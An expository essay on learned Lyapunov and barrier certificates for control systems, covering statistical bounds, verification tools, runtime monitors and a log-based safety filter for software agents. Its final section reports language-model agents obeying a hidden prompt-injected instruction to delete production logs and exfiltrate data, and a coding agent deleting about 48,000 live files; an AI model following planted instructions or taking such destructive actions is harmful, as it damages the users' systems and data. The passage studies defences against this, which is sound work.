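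Boffi and colleagues ran their most realistic test on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot receives a random horizontal push, and a hand-tuned controller returns it to standing. They trained a Lyapunov function on 50,000 of these recoveries and checked it on 10,000 new ones, counting a run as a failure if the function did not decrease as required at even one of 199 steps. Over 30 repetitions, the median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11%, at 99% confidence.

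If the function had passed on all 10,000 test runs, the bound would have been below 0.05%. A bound of 1.11% implies that the function failed on about 80 of the 10,000 runs in a typical repetition. It is therefore not a valid certificate in the strict sense, although the robot did not necessarily fall over when the function failed to decrease. The 1.11% bound also applies only to pushes from the same distribution, on the same simulated robot with the same controller.

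Boffi and colleagues also show what it would cost to turn this probability into a claim about all states. Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions, and those whose runs break a condition take up a share $\varepsilon$ of its volume. A smaller ball of radius $r$ takes up a share $r^p$, so the bad starting states cannot fill any ball with a radius above $\varepsilon^{1/p}$. Every starting state that is not too close to the edge therefore has a good one within that distance. If runs that start close together also stay close together, a slightly weaker version of the Lyapunov condition carries over from the good run to its neighbour. The argument breaks down only in a ball around the target, whose radius $\zeta$ shrinks in proportion to the square root of $\varepsilon^{1/p}$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $k/n$ and solving for the number of runs gives

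$$n \gtrsim k\,\zeta^{-2p}$$

For a radius of 0.1, this is $10^4 k$ runs in two dimensions and $10^{12} k$ in six. Halving the radius takes 16 times as many runs in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in six. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of runs grows rather than exactly how many are needed. With $k = 1{,}000$, the six-dimensional case needs around $10^{15}$ runs, which would take about 30 years at a million runs per second. Boffi and colleagues note that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. A claim about new runs from the same distribution needs far fewer runs. For a six-dimensional system they tested, 4,000 runs gave a median error bound of 5.85%.

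In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) compared the two types of guarantee on the same systems. For an electric motor with two state variables, they trained a barrier function on 1,000 runs and showed with 99% confidence that at most 1% of new runs would break its conditions. An earlier method that guarantees safety on all runs needed 257,149 samples, each a pair of successive states, for the same confidence. On a system with four state variables, the earlier method gave no useful confidence even with $10^{19}$ samples, while their method still bounded the share of new runs that would break the conditions at about 2% using 1,000 runs.

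The weaker guarantee is much easier to obtain because it allows some runs to be unsafe. In another experiment, Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe region until some runs entered it. They could still train what they call a probabilistic barrier certificate, but its error bound was 38.7%, although only about 1.3% of new runs were unsafe. Counting the unsafe runs in the training data gave a tighter bound of 3.8%. On their main test system, where every run is safe, counting gave a bound of 1.1% in six seconds, while the certificate gave 4.4% after two hours.

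A learned certificate is worse than a count of crashes for claims about new runs from the same distribution. But an engineer can evaluate its conditions at states that no run has visited, or use it to design a controller.

### A good policy with a poor barrier

Tan and colleagues did evaluate the conditions away from the policy's usual states. They used CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. An episode ends if the cart gets 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts by 12 degrees, and the maximum score is 500 steps.

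Tan and colleagues train a network to learn the *value* of each state, which is the number of safe steps remaining, with later steps counting for less. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the pole can stay up forever has a value of 100, and one from which it must fall within ten steps has a value below 10. Subtracting 50 from the value gives the barrier $h$. They prove that $h$ works as a barrier if the learned value is close enough to the true value at every state. But the usual training method corrects the network only at states visited in rollouts.

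They measured the result in three ways. First, they ran the network's own policy, which always takes the higher-valued action, to see how well it balances the pole. Second, they sampled states from across the state space and checked how often both barrier conditions hold, with $\alpha = 0.1$. Third, they used the barrier as a *safety filter* on a random policy. The filter replaces any action valued below 50 with the highest-valued action, and the score is the number of steps before a failure. This last test is closest to how engineers use barriers in practice, where the filter often has to correct a policy it was not trained with.

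Tan and colleagues trained networks in five settings, with five random seeds each. Besides a plain network, they tried limiting the output to the range that true values can take, adding extra training on unsafe states, and combining the two. These four settings began training episodes from a wide variety of states. The last setting combined both changes but used CartPole's ordinary starting states. The averages for three of the settings were as follows:

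| Network | Score of its own policy (maximum 500) | Sampled states where both conditions hold | Sampled states with $h \ge 0$ | Steps survived by the filtered random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 47.6% | 76.7% | 9.4 |
| Limited output | 500 | 75.2% | 47.7% | 21.3 |
| Extra training on unsafe states | 465 | 60.3% | 59.5% | 21.3 |

The plain network balanced the pole for 493 steps, but its barrier conditions held at only 47.6% of the sampled states (standard deviation 14 percentage points), and the filter built from it lasted about nine steps. Extra training on unsafe states improved the barrier but lowered the policy's score, so the score does not rank the networks' barriers correctly. The differences are uncertain because there were only five seeds, but Tan and colleagues found the same overall pattern, in which the usual measures of success in reinforcement learning did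 not distinguish good barriers from bad ones.

One reason is that a policy that balances well visits little of the state space. Runs of a policy trained for reward did not reach both ends of the safe part of the track, but a run under a good barrier did.

Both changes together raised the share of states that met the conditions to about 100%, and the resulting networks also made the best filters. This held even without the varied starting states, which mainly enlarged the region where $h \ge 0$. So ordinary starting states do not always produce an invalid barrier if training gets information about unsafe states in some other way. But even the best filter failed in some episodes, which Tan and colleagues attribute to checking the conditions only on a sample.

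The figures 493 and 47.6% measure different things, and Tan and colleagues do not report how often the barrier conditions hold at the states the policy visits by itself. The step condition with $\alpha = 0.1$ is also stricter than safety requires, because it fails whenever $h$ must drop by more than 10% in a step, even if $h$ stays nonnegative. Some of the 52.4% of states that failed the test may therefore be harmless.

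Other violating states may be impossible to reach. An episode ends once the pole passes 12 degrees, so no run reaches a state where it leans at 20 degrees, and a barrier that is wrong only there poses no danger. Tan and colleagues observe that most unsafe states may lie beyond a thin boundary, out of reach. Extra training on unsafe states raised the share that met the conditions from 47.6% to 60.3%, which suggests that some of the plain network's violations were harmless in this way. The paper does not separate reachable from unreachable states, so the number of harmless violations is unknown.

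The filter test avoids this objection because random actions and corrections lead only to reachable states. In that test, the plain network's barrier allowed a failure after about nine steps. Filters built from better networks lasted longer, so starting states where failure was unavoidable are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Unreachable states may still account for much of the 52.4%.

### Changing the starting states, the training data and the dynamics

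*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) varies the starting states directly. It compares learned control barrier functions (CBFs), which are barriers that a controller uses to choose safe actions, with ones designed by hand from the distance to obstacles. The paper tests each barrier in 288 simulated runs that start from rest and 288 that start at high speed.

On a simulated aircraft that takes off vertically, controllers using two of the hand-designed barriers collided in one and three of 288 runs that started from rest. From fast starts that the barriers classed as safe, the same controllers collided in 26 of 138 runs (19%) and 84 of 235 (36%). A test that began only from rest would have put the collision rate at around 1% or lower.

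The learned barriers did better. They had no collisions from rest and none from fast starts inside their own safe regions, which included 187 starts for a simple point mass, 70 for the aircraft and 48 for each of two versions on a third vehicle. This is good evidence that a learned barrier can hold beyond the easiest starts, though 48 runs without a collision only bound the collision rate at about 6%. From fast starts in general, the learned barriers collided in between 47 and 183 of 288 runs. In many of those runs, braking alone could not have prevented a collision. For the aircraft, braking could have prevented a collision from 148 of the 288 fast starts, and the learned barrier collided in 11 of those 148. A fair test of a barrier therefore needs difficult starting states and a record of which ones the barrier classes as safe and which ones at least one controller could survive.

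How well a learned barrier prevents failures also depends on which policy produced its training data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trained one barrier on runs of a reference policy that produces both safe and unsafe behaviour, and another on runs collected while a policy was learning to imitate a safe expert. On a simple navigation task, the first barrier had no collisions and the second had a collision rate of 2.2%. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues tested barriers on three simulated walking robots, those trained only on data from a random policy protected the robots best in two of the three cases, ahead of barriers trained on expert data. Experts seldom come close to failing, so their runs contain little information about which states lead to failure.

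A certificate can also fail because the system changes. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, point out that getting the error below 1% can take tens of thousands of runs. In practice these have to come from a simulator, which never matches the real machine exactly. They trained a Lyapunov function on 1,000 runs of a damped pendulum and tested it on pendulums with slightly different dynamics. In one test, where the pendulum was 10% longer and heavier, the function certified none of the new runs at the rate of decrease it was trained for.

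The proof fails even though the heavier pendulum still swings to rest. Zhang and colleagues then trained a second function on runs with disturbances chosen to make certification as hard as possible, and it certified every run in all four of their tests. They also proved that, for sufficiently stable systems, this training needs hardly any more runs than ordinary training. The guarantee covers disturbances up to a chosen size, so it depends on the engineer's estimate of how far reality can differ from the simulator.

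Another option is to keep checking the certificate after release. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, are concerned that a learned barrier may look sound on its training data and fail elsewhere. In the stochastic systems they study, the barrier $B$ must never be negative, must be at least 1 at every unsafe state, and must not increase on average from any state. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of $B$ at the start.

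Their monitor treats each step as a bet against the barrier. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $1 + \lambda\delta$ after every step, where $\delta$ is the change in $B$ and $\lambda$ is a stake fixed before the step. If the barrier is valid, the score does not grow on average, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of going off during an episode, no matter how long the episode lasts. In a test on a robot policy that takes images and language as input, linking the alarm to a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs.

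The monitor collects evidence at the states the system reaches in deployment, which no test before release can do, but that evidence takes time to accumulate. If every step multiplied the score by 1.5, the alarm would come at the eighth step. The parcel robot goes from a normal approach to a broken door in a single step, so any alarm would come after the crash. Cao and colleagues make clear that the monitor detects that the barrier has lost statistical support and does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe.

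A network can be designed so that some conditions hold at every state, without any sampling. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, computes the distance to the obstacles directly and has the network learn only a nonnegative correction to subtract from it. The separation condition therefore holds for every obstacle the robot has detected, because an error in the correction cannot make a position inside one count as safe. The step condition still depends on the learned correction, which has to account for speed and braking, so Derajić calls the resulting functions barrier candidates. To turn a candidate into a certificate, someone has to prove the step condition over the whole region.

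## Checking a certificate over the whole region

A trained network can serve as a certificate only after someone verifies that it meets the required conditions over the whole region. Engineers usually combine this check with training, because a failed check can reveal a state where the network violates a condition, which is useful training data.

### Training against counterexamples

A *counterexample* is a state at which the network breaks one of the certificate's conditions. Counterexample-guided training repeats four steps:

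1. Train the network on sampled states.
2. Look for counterexamples anywhere in the region.
3. If there are any, add them to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If there are none, accept the certificate.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) illustrate one round of this loop in *Hyperlyve*, using a small system with two state variables. Their candidate Lyapunov function, a network with eight neurons, divided the state space into sixteen regions, and their tool found counterexamples in ten of them. The system settles at its target from every starting state, so the fault lay in the certificate. Before retraining, they replace each counterexample to the decrease condition with the worst violation nearby, so that the network learns from the hardest states.

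The training loss is still an average over states, but it now includes states chosen because the network fails there. The value of the final certificate depends on the search in step 2, which may find no violations either because none exist or because it missed the part of the region that contains them.

### Searching for violations and proving that none exist

The searches that need the least computation follow a gradient. They start from random states and repeatedly make the small change that most increases the violation. Each run climbs towards a nearby peak, so it can miss a violation elsewhere, and many runs may end at the same peak. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) add randomness to every step to keep the runs apart. With barriers trained this way, their policies learned tasks with two to four state variables without any safety violations, but Luo and Ma say they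 offer no end-to-end formal guarantee.

A gradient search is usually better than random sampling at finding violations. But when it finds none, we can't even use the rule of three to bound the violation rate, because that rule applies only to random draws.

A proof has to cover states that nobody evaluates individually. One way is to calculate a limit on how fast the relevant quantity can change, rather than assume one as the smoothness assumption did earlier. Suppose the parcel robot again brakes from two metres per second, half a metre from an obstacle, and the claim is that it stops in time on every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 0.8. Let $r(\mu)$ be its distance from the obstacle when it stops on a floor with coefficient $\mu$. At coefficients of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, $r(\mu)$ is 9.2, 16.0, 20.9 and 24.5 centimetres.

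These four results alone say nothing about a floor at 0.55. But the formula for braking distance also shows that, in this range, $r$ changes by at most 82 centimetres per unit of friction. Call this slope bound $K$ and the spacing of the grid $\Delta$. Every coefficient in the range is within $\Delta/2 = 0.05$ of a grid point, so

$$r(\mu) \ge \min_i r(\mu_i) - \frac{K\Delta}{2} = 9.2 - 4.1 = 5.1 \text{ cm}$$

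Four calculations prove the claim for infinitely many floors. If the range started at 0.42, where only 1.5 centimetres remain and the slope bound rises to 116, the same spacing would allow a drop of 5.8 centimetres, and the check would fail even though the robot does stop on all these floors. With a spacing of 0.02, the possible drop would be 1.2 centimetres and the check would pass, but this requires 20 grid points. A grid with 20 points for each of six state variables would have 64 million points.

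Neural network verifiers are designed to avoid such large grids. *Bound propagation* takes a whole box of states and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron could produce. If the final range meets the condition, so does every state in the box. If it does not, *branch and bound* splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes, which give tighter ranges. The widely used tool α,β-CROWN works this way.

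*Constraint solvers* treat the network and the system as a set of equations and try to show that no state satisfies them and violates the condition. Some handle networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, by treating each neuron as a switch with two settings. The solver dReal accepts a wider range of equations but works to a numerical tolerance, so it can report false counterexamples.

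*Exact enumeration* also relies on these switches. Once every switch is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear on each. Yarbrough and colleagues list every region. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so if the function is positive at every corner of a region, it is positive throughout. Its slope is also constant within the region, so to check that the function decreases, they only need to bound the system's own motion, which they do with bound propagation and branch and bound.

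Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Violations left by sampled training

In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) trained barriers for a neural network that steers a simulated car along a track. Each barrier is zero on the boundary of the safe region and has to increase as the car moves from any point on that boundary, so that the car turns back inside. They divided the boundary into small cells and calculated a lower bound on the rate of increase in each cell.

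In a model where the tyres can slip sideways, the first barrier violated its conditions on more than half of the boundary. After 440 rounds of retraining, which took a little over six hours, 86.4% of the boundary passed. Qin and colleagues call the result an *almost-barrier*, because the car might still leave the safe region through the remaining 13.6%.

A working controller can also have a faulty certificate. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then retrained both on counterexamples. They compared three checks: simulated runs from random starting states, a gradient search for violations, and a formal proof. On a cart-pole and on a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, every result of the first stage passed the simulated runs, but none passed either of the other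 checks. After the second stage, all passed the gradient search, and those for the cart-pole also passed the formal proof.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for systems subject to random disturbances. Their certificates give a lower limit on the probability that a system reaches its goal before it enters an unsafe state. They checked networks given only ordinary training on samples at 100,000 or more random states and found a violation in every case study, though possibly at only one of those states.

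### How far proofs reach

Formal proofs can be quick for systems with two state variables. In tests by Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN took about four seconds or less for each such system, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. For the four-variable cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal produced no result. For the six-variable quadrotor, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that the quadrotor never leaves a certain region once inside it, which is weaker than proving that it settles at its target.

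On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, even the gradient check failed. After prolonged retraining, longer searches from more starting points still often found violations. Yet when Li and colleagues simulated more than a million flights from the region they had claimed, all of them settled. By the rule of three, no more than about three in a million flights from similar starts should fail. This is strong evidence that the controller works from such starts, but the Lyapunov function does not prove that it works from other starts.

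Kong and colleagues build the proof into training. They divide the state space into cells, use bound propagation to calculate the worst possible violation in each cell, and train the network to bring the total to zero. When the total reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate. To limit the number of cells, they split those with the largest possible violations and merge neighbours that pass easily.

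On systems that differ only in their number of state variables, this took 14 seconds with two variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. The number of cells grew from about 600 to 342,000. An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables.

For a system with ten variables, Kong and colleagues give only a statistical guarantee. They adjust just the last layer of the network, using 100,000 sampled states, which takes about ten seconds. This shows with extremely high confidence that the conditions fail on at most 0.13% of states drawn in the same way. But the certificate limits the probability of failure only if the conditions also hold in that last 0.13%, so their guarantee is the weaker kind that Boffi and colleagues get from rollouts.

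### What enumeration adds

When a gradient search misses a violation, the loop sends an invalid certificate to a slow formal verifier, which finds the violation and starts another round of training. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this waste by mapping where violations lie. They label random states by whether the certificate fails there, then fit many decision trees to the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the researchers draw new training states from the boxes likely to contain violations. This map is statistical and can miss violations, so a constraint solver still has to provide the final proof.

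They compared the two approaches on five tasks. The times include both retraining and proof, and are averages of three runs:

| Task | State variables | With gradient search | With enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

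Enumeration was faster than gradient search on every task, though the networks were small (two layers of 32 neurons) and the runs varied widely. For the unicycle and the robot arm, the standard deviation with gradient search was larger than the mean. On the robot arm, enumeration also increased the share of safe starting states inside the certified region from 49% to 70%. It brought no such gain on the cart-pole, where straight-sided boxes fit the curved edge of the violating region poorly.

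In the method of Yarbrough and colleagues, by contrast, the enumeration is exact and forms part of the proof. They compared its speed with that of α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Vibecheck, on finished Lyapunov functions:

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 33 s | 8 s | 12 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143 s |
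| Epidemic model | 5 | 140 s | over 1 hour | 3 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3 s |

The whole loop, including training, took 77 seconds for the ten-variable epidemic and 53 minutes for the robot arm. The arm has fewer variables, but its motion is more complicated, and its certificate has about 3,000 linear regions, compared with about 100 for the epidemic. The epidemic result shows that five variables is not a general limit on formal proof. These times are not directly comparable with those of Kong and colleagues, whose systems have random disturbances that make the conditions harder to check.

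Counterexamples become harder to find as a certificate improves. With an early candidate for the robot arm, all three tools found a violation within three seconds. A later candidate violated its conditions in only one region. Hyperlyve found that violation in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck had not found it after an hour. Someone who stopped either of the slower tools after half an hour would have seen no violation, even though the certificate was invalid.

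### What a full proof assumes

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, so proving that the parcel robot always stops in time on a dry floor does not show that it will stop in time in the wet corridor. Qin and colleagues estimated how their car responds to its controls by sampling the simulator, so even the finding that 86.4% of the boundary passed depends on those estimates.

Clement and colleagues proved that a backup controller keeps a model racing car inside a safe region. The proof uses a corridor of constant width and a neural network that approximates the car's motion. In a more realistic simulator with obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the controller collided in four of five runs. They also built a *shield*, which allows a planned action if the next state stays inside the certified region and otherwise switches to the backup controller. With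 emergency braking added, the shielded car had no collisions in five runs, though five clean runs only rule out collision rates above about 45%. The shield's formal guarantee holds only if the network exactly matches the car's motion under the backup controller.

A system can also leave the region where its certificate was checked. In one of Yarbrough and colleagues' benchmarks, the state variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ both run from −10 to 10, and $x_1$ changes at the rate $-x_1 + x_1x_2$. At the corner where both equal 10, this rate is 90, so the system immediately leaves the box and enters states where nobody has checked the certificate. This system is known to settle eventually, but in general, meeting the certificate's conditions inside a box does not guarantee that. Li and colleagues therefore add a condition that prevents runs from crossing the edge of their region.

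Most methods also leave a small region around the target unchecked, because the required decrease shrinks to zero there and rounding errors make the check unreliable. In Hyperlyve, this region extends only a millionth of a unit in each direction.

Finally, a proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. A Lyapunov function shows that a robot arm settles at its target, but the arm may hit something on the way. Kong and colleagues proved that their systems reach the goal safely with a probability of at least 95%, which still allows an average of one failure in twenty runs.

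### Monitoring a certificate that nobody has proved

When a full proof isn't feasible, engineers can check the certificate while the system operates. Qin and colleagues designed a monitor that calculates whether the car could reach an uncertified part of the boundary within 50 time steps, assuming the worst possible bends in the track. This gives a human driver time to take over if the model of the car is accurate.

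The betting monitor that Cao and colleagues built needs no model of the system, but it guarantees only a limit on false alarms. They used a constraint solver to show that a barrier was invalid, then tried the monitor on it. Without intervention, 43% of runs left the safe region, and stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

Cao and colleagues introduced faults, such as rotated movement commands, into 180 runs of a robot arm. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs without a monitor and in 19 when the monitor's alarm locked its brakes. To get the number down to 19, they used a lower alarm threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Some faults pushed it out within 35 to 39 steps, too quickly for the monitor to stop it.

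## A certificate built from an agent's own logs

The proofs in the previous section need equations for how a system moves. Nobody has these equations for software agents that edit files and send email, but these agents log every call they make and what happened next. Baheri and Wei use such logs to build a safety filter, which checks each call before it runs. They also calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent behind the filter does irreversible harm. The logs in their main experiment contain no harm, so they have to certify safety on routes that no logged episode took.

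### A file system with two ways to do harm

The agent works in a simulated file system. Its task is to change a file in a protected production directory after getting confirmation. Each time it reads a file, it has a 50% chance of getting the confirmation. It can also write, delete, send data out, change permissions to get into production, or halt, which hands control to a human and ends the episode safely. Calls misfire 12% of the time, and an episode ends after at most ten calls.

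The agent does harm if it enters production without confirmation and then writes or deletes there. It also does harm if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends data out.

The agent's full state includes its transcript and is too large to analyse. Baheri and Wei replace the full state with the answers to four yes-or-no questions, called *predicates*: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Each set of answers is an *abstract state*, and the filter has to decide on 96 pairs of an abstract state and a call.

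The logs cover 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that does the task well and takes neither harmful route. They contain a lot of data wherever this agent goes, but no records of the harmful routes. Among the pairs with enough data to use, the rarest has 9,118 records.

### How zero records become zero risk

One option is to certify the logging agent alone. Its certified risk is zero, which is correct for that agent. But a filter based on this result blocks no actions, and an adversarial controller whose actions pass through it still causes harm with probability 1.

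The *plug-in estimate* is meant to cover other controllers too. It estimates how the file system responds to each call by counting, and treats the result as exact:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent made call $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is how many of those calls led to state $s'$. If the agent never made the call, the ratio $N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$ is zero divided by zero. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a common convention that sets the probability of every outcome of an untried call to zero, so its estimated probability of leading to harm is also zero. Baheri and Wei's plug-in filter likewise gives the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certifies zero risk and forbids nothing. The adversary again does harm with probability 1.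 It needs only two successful calls out of ten, so it will almost always succeed if misfires have no effect.

### Using the worst outcome the data allow

Baheri and Wei replace each estimate with a *confidence set*, which contains every distribution of outcomes that the data cannot rule out. They first list the possible outcomes of each call. If a call has $k$ possible outcomes and $n$ records, its set contains all distributions over those outcomes whose total difference from the estimate is at most

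$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,m}{\delta}}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that any of the sets misses the truth, here 5%. With two outcomes, 4,000 records and 96 pairs, $\beta$ is 0.064. Moving probability from one outcome to another changes both, so the worst distribution in the set makes the more dangerous outcome 3.2 percentage points more likely than the estimate does.

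A pair with fewer than $n$ records gets the widest possible set, which contains every distribution over the listed outcomes, including one in which the worst outcome is certain.

Baheri and Wei choose $n$ before looking at the logs and use only the first $n$ records for each pair, because an agent's own choices can bias the counts. For example, if an agent keeps reading until it gets confirmation and each read succeeds half the time, the share of successful reads in an episode averages 69%, because every episode stops on a success. Discarding the surplus records makes the filter stricter. In a separate experiment on a grid, the filter forbade 50.5% of pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% with all the data.

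The next step is to calculate the risk. Let $\bar{V}_k(s)$ be the upper limit on the probability of harm within the next $k$ calls from state $s$. It is always 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has halted. From any other state, $\bar{V}_0(s)$ is 0, and

$$\bar{V}_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\;\max_{q \in C(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar{V}_{k-1}(s')$$

where $D(s)$ is the set of calls that the filter permits in $s$, and $C(s,a)$ is the confidence set for call $a$. In words, the calculation assumes that the controller picks the most dangerous permitted call and that the file system responds in the most dangerous way the data allow.

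Consider an agent that is in production with write access but without confirmation. Call this state $x$. The logs contain no write from $x$. Suppose its listed outcomes are harm and, if the call misfires, no change. The widest set includes the distribution in which harm is certain, so if the filter permits the write,

$$\bar{V}_1(x) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

One call earlier, the agent is outside production without confirmation, in state $y$. The logs contain no permission change from $y$ either. If this call can lead only to $x$ or back to $y$, then

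$$\bar{V}_2(y) = 1 \times \bar{V}_1(x) + 0 \times \bar{V}_1(y) = 1$$

The plug-in estimate for this route is 0. If a misfire changes nothing, the true probability of harm within two calls is $0.88^2$, or about 77%. The new limit overstates this probability, which is a safer error than understating it.

The filter then forbids calls until the limit for a whole episode is at most 5%. If it forbids permission changes before confirmation, it closes the route through $x$ while still letting the agent read files. Halting is always permitted, so some filter always meets the 5% threshold, even if it permits nothing else. An untried call can also stay permitted if none of its listed outcomes can lead to harm.

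Earlier work also penalised the unknown. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) trained policies on fixed datasets by sending every poorly known state-action pair to a heavily penalised terminal state. Without such a penalty, a policy trained in a learned model tends to exploit the model's errors. Older algorithms such as R-MAX also divided pairs into known and unknown, but they did so to encourage exploration rather than caution.

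### Five filters from the same logs

Baheri and Wei built five filters from the sandbox logs and averaged the results over 200 repetitions:

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial controller | Share of pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the logging agent | 0 (that agent only) | 1 | 0% |
| Plug-in estimate | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Count threshold | none | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
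| Confidence sets | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The count threshold forbids any pair with fewer than ten records. It is safe here because the harmful calls have no records, but it also forbids many harmless calls that the logging agent had no reason to make. It gives no certificate, and ten harmless records alone would limit the risk of a call to only about 26%. The Bayesian filter forbids twice as much as the confidence sets, and its guarantee depends on a prior.

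A competent agent succeeds in 99% of episodes with all five filters, and none of them ever blocks it. Testing the filters on that agent would therefore not reveal that two of them are useless against an adversary.

Point estimates can also mislead when every state-action pair has some data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) tested filters on three types of simulated task, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per pair. Filters that treated the estimates as exact often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Filters that allowed for uncertainty met it but earned less reward when data were scarce. On one task, the smallest samples were not enough to build this second kind of filter.

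### A limit for every controller behind the filter

The certificate holds for every controller that makes only permitted calls, whereas many barrier functions certify only one controller. A controller's risk in any state is an average over the calls it might make, so it can't exceed the risk of the worst permitted call. Memory and randomness don't help an adversary, because Baheri and Wei assume that what happens next depends only on the abstract state and the call. A developer can therefore replace the language model without recalculating the certificate, as long as the tools, permissions and environment stay the same.

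Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) also learn from logs in *ProbGuard*, but they model the agent and its surroundings together, so a new agent needs a new model. They add one imaginary record to every transition that the domain's rules allow, so that unseen transitions aren't treated as impossible. With these records, a guarantee for self-driving cars needed an impractical amount of data, so they went back to raw frequencies there. On household tasks, their strictest monitor reduced unsafe episodes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but it also reduced task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%.

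Baheri and Wei checked their limit on the grid, where they knew the true probabilities. They drew 100 datasets at each of two sizes and built a filter from each. The true worst-case risk was below the certified limit all 200 times. With the larger datasets, the limit averaged 7.4% and the true risk 0.8%, so the method is very conservative.

They then put seven controllers behind the sandbox filter for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two temperatures. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the filter, between zero and 84.7% of episodes were unsafe, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe.

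By the rule of three, this bounds each controller's unsafe rate at 2% and the average over all seven at 0.29%, with 95% confidence. Both bounds hold only for this task and this mix of attacked and ordinary episodes. For attacked episodes alone, 39 clean runs bound a controller's rate at only about 7%. Some runs also add little information. At temperature zero, the smallest model always began with a forbidden permission change, never completed the task, and ended by halting. The case for safety with an eighth controller therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

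Without the filter, the largest of the three models followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter stopped every attack by blocking the deletion, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. At temperature zero, the middle-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that logs made without a filter need not show how an agent will behave once a filter blocks its calls. The worst-case limit allows for any such reaction, but it can't be used to predict how useful the agent will be.

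### What the predicates and lists leave out

In the sandbox, the certificate depends more on the lists of outcomes than on the 4,000 episodes. A certified risk of zero means that the permitted calls have almost no listed way of leading to harm. If one permitted call had harm on its list and 4,000 harmless records, the limit would be 3.2% per call and about 28% over ten calls, far above the 5% budget. The exact binomial intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use would give about 0.2% per call and 2% over ten, but they draw a fixed number of samples from a simulator instead of using an agent's logs.

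If a possible outcome is missing from the list, the guarantee fails. In September 2026, a developer reported that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment and treated links to the live files as ordinary folders. An engineer listing the possible outcomes of deleting a test folder could easily have left out the loss of live files.

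Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome instead of relying on a list. With enough records, they can then rule out an outcome that never appears, but the assumption excludes failures rarer than that minimum.

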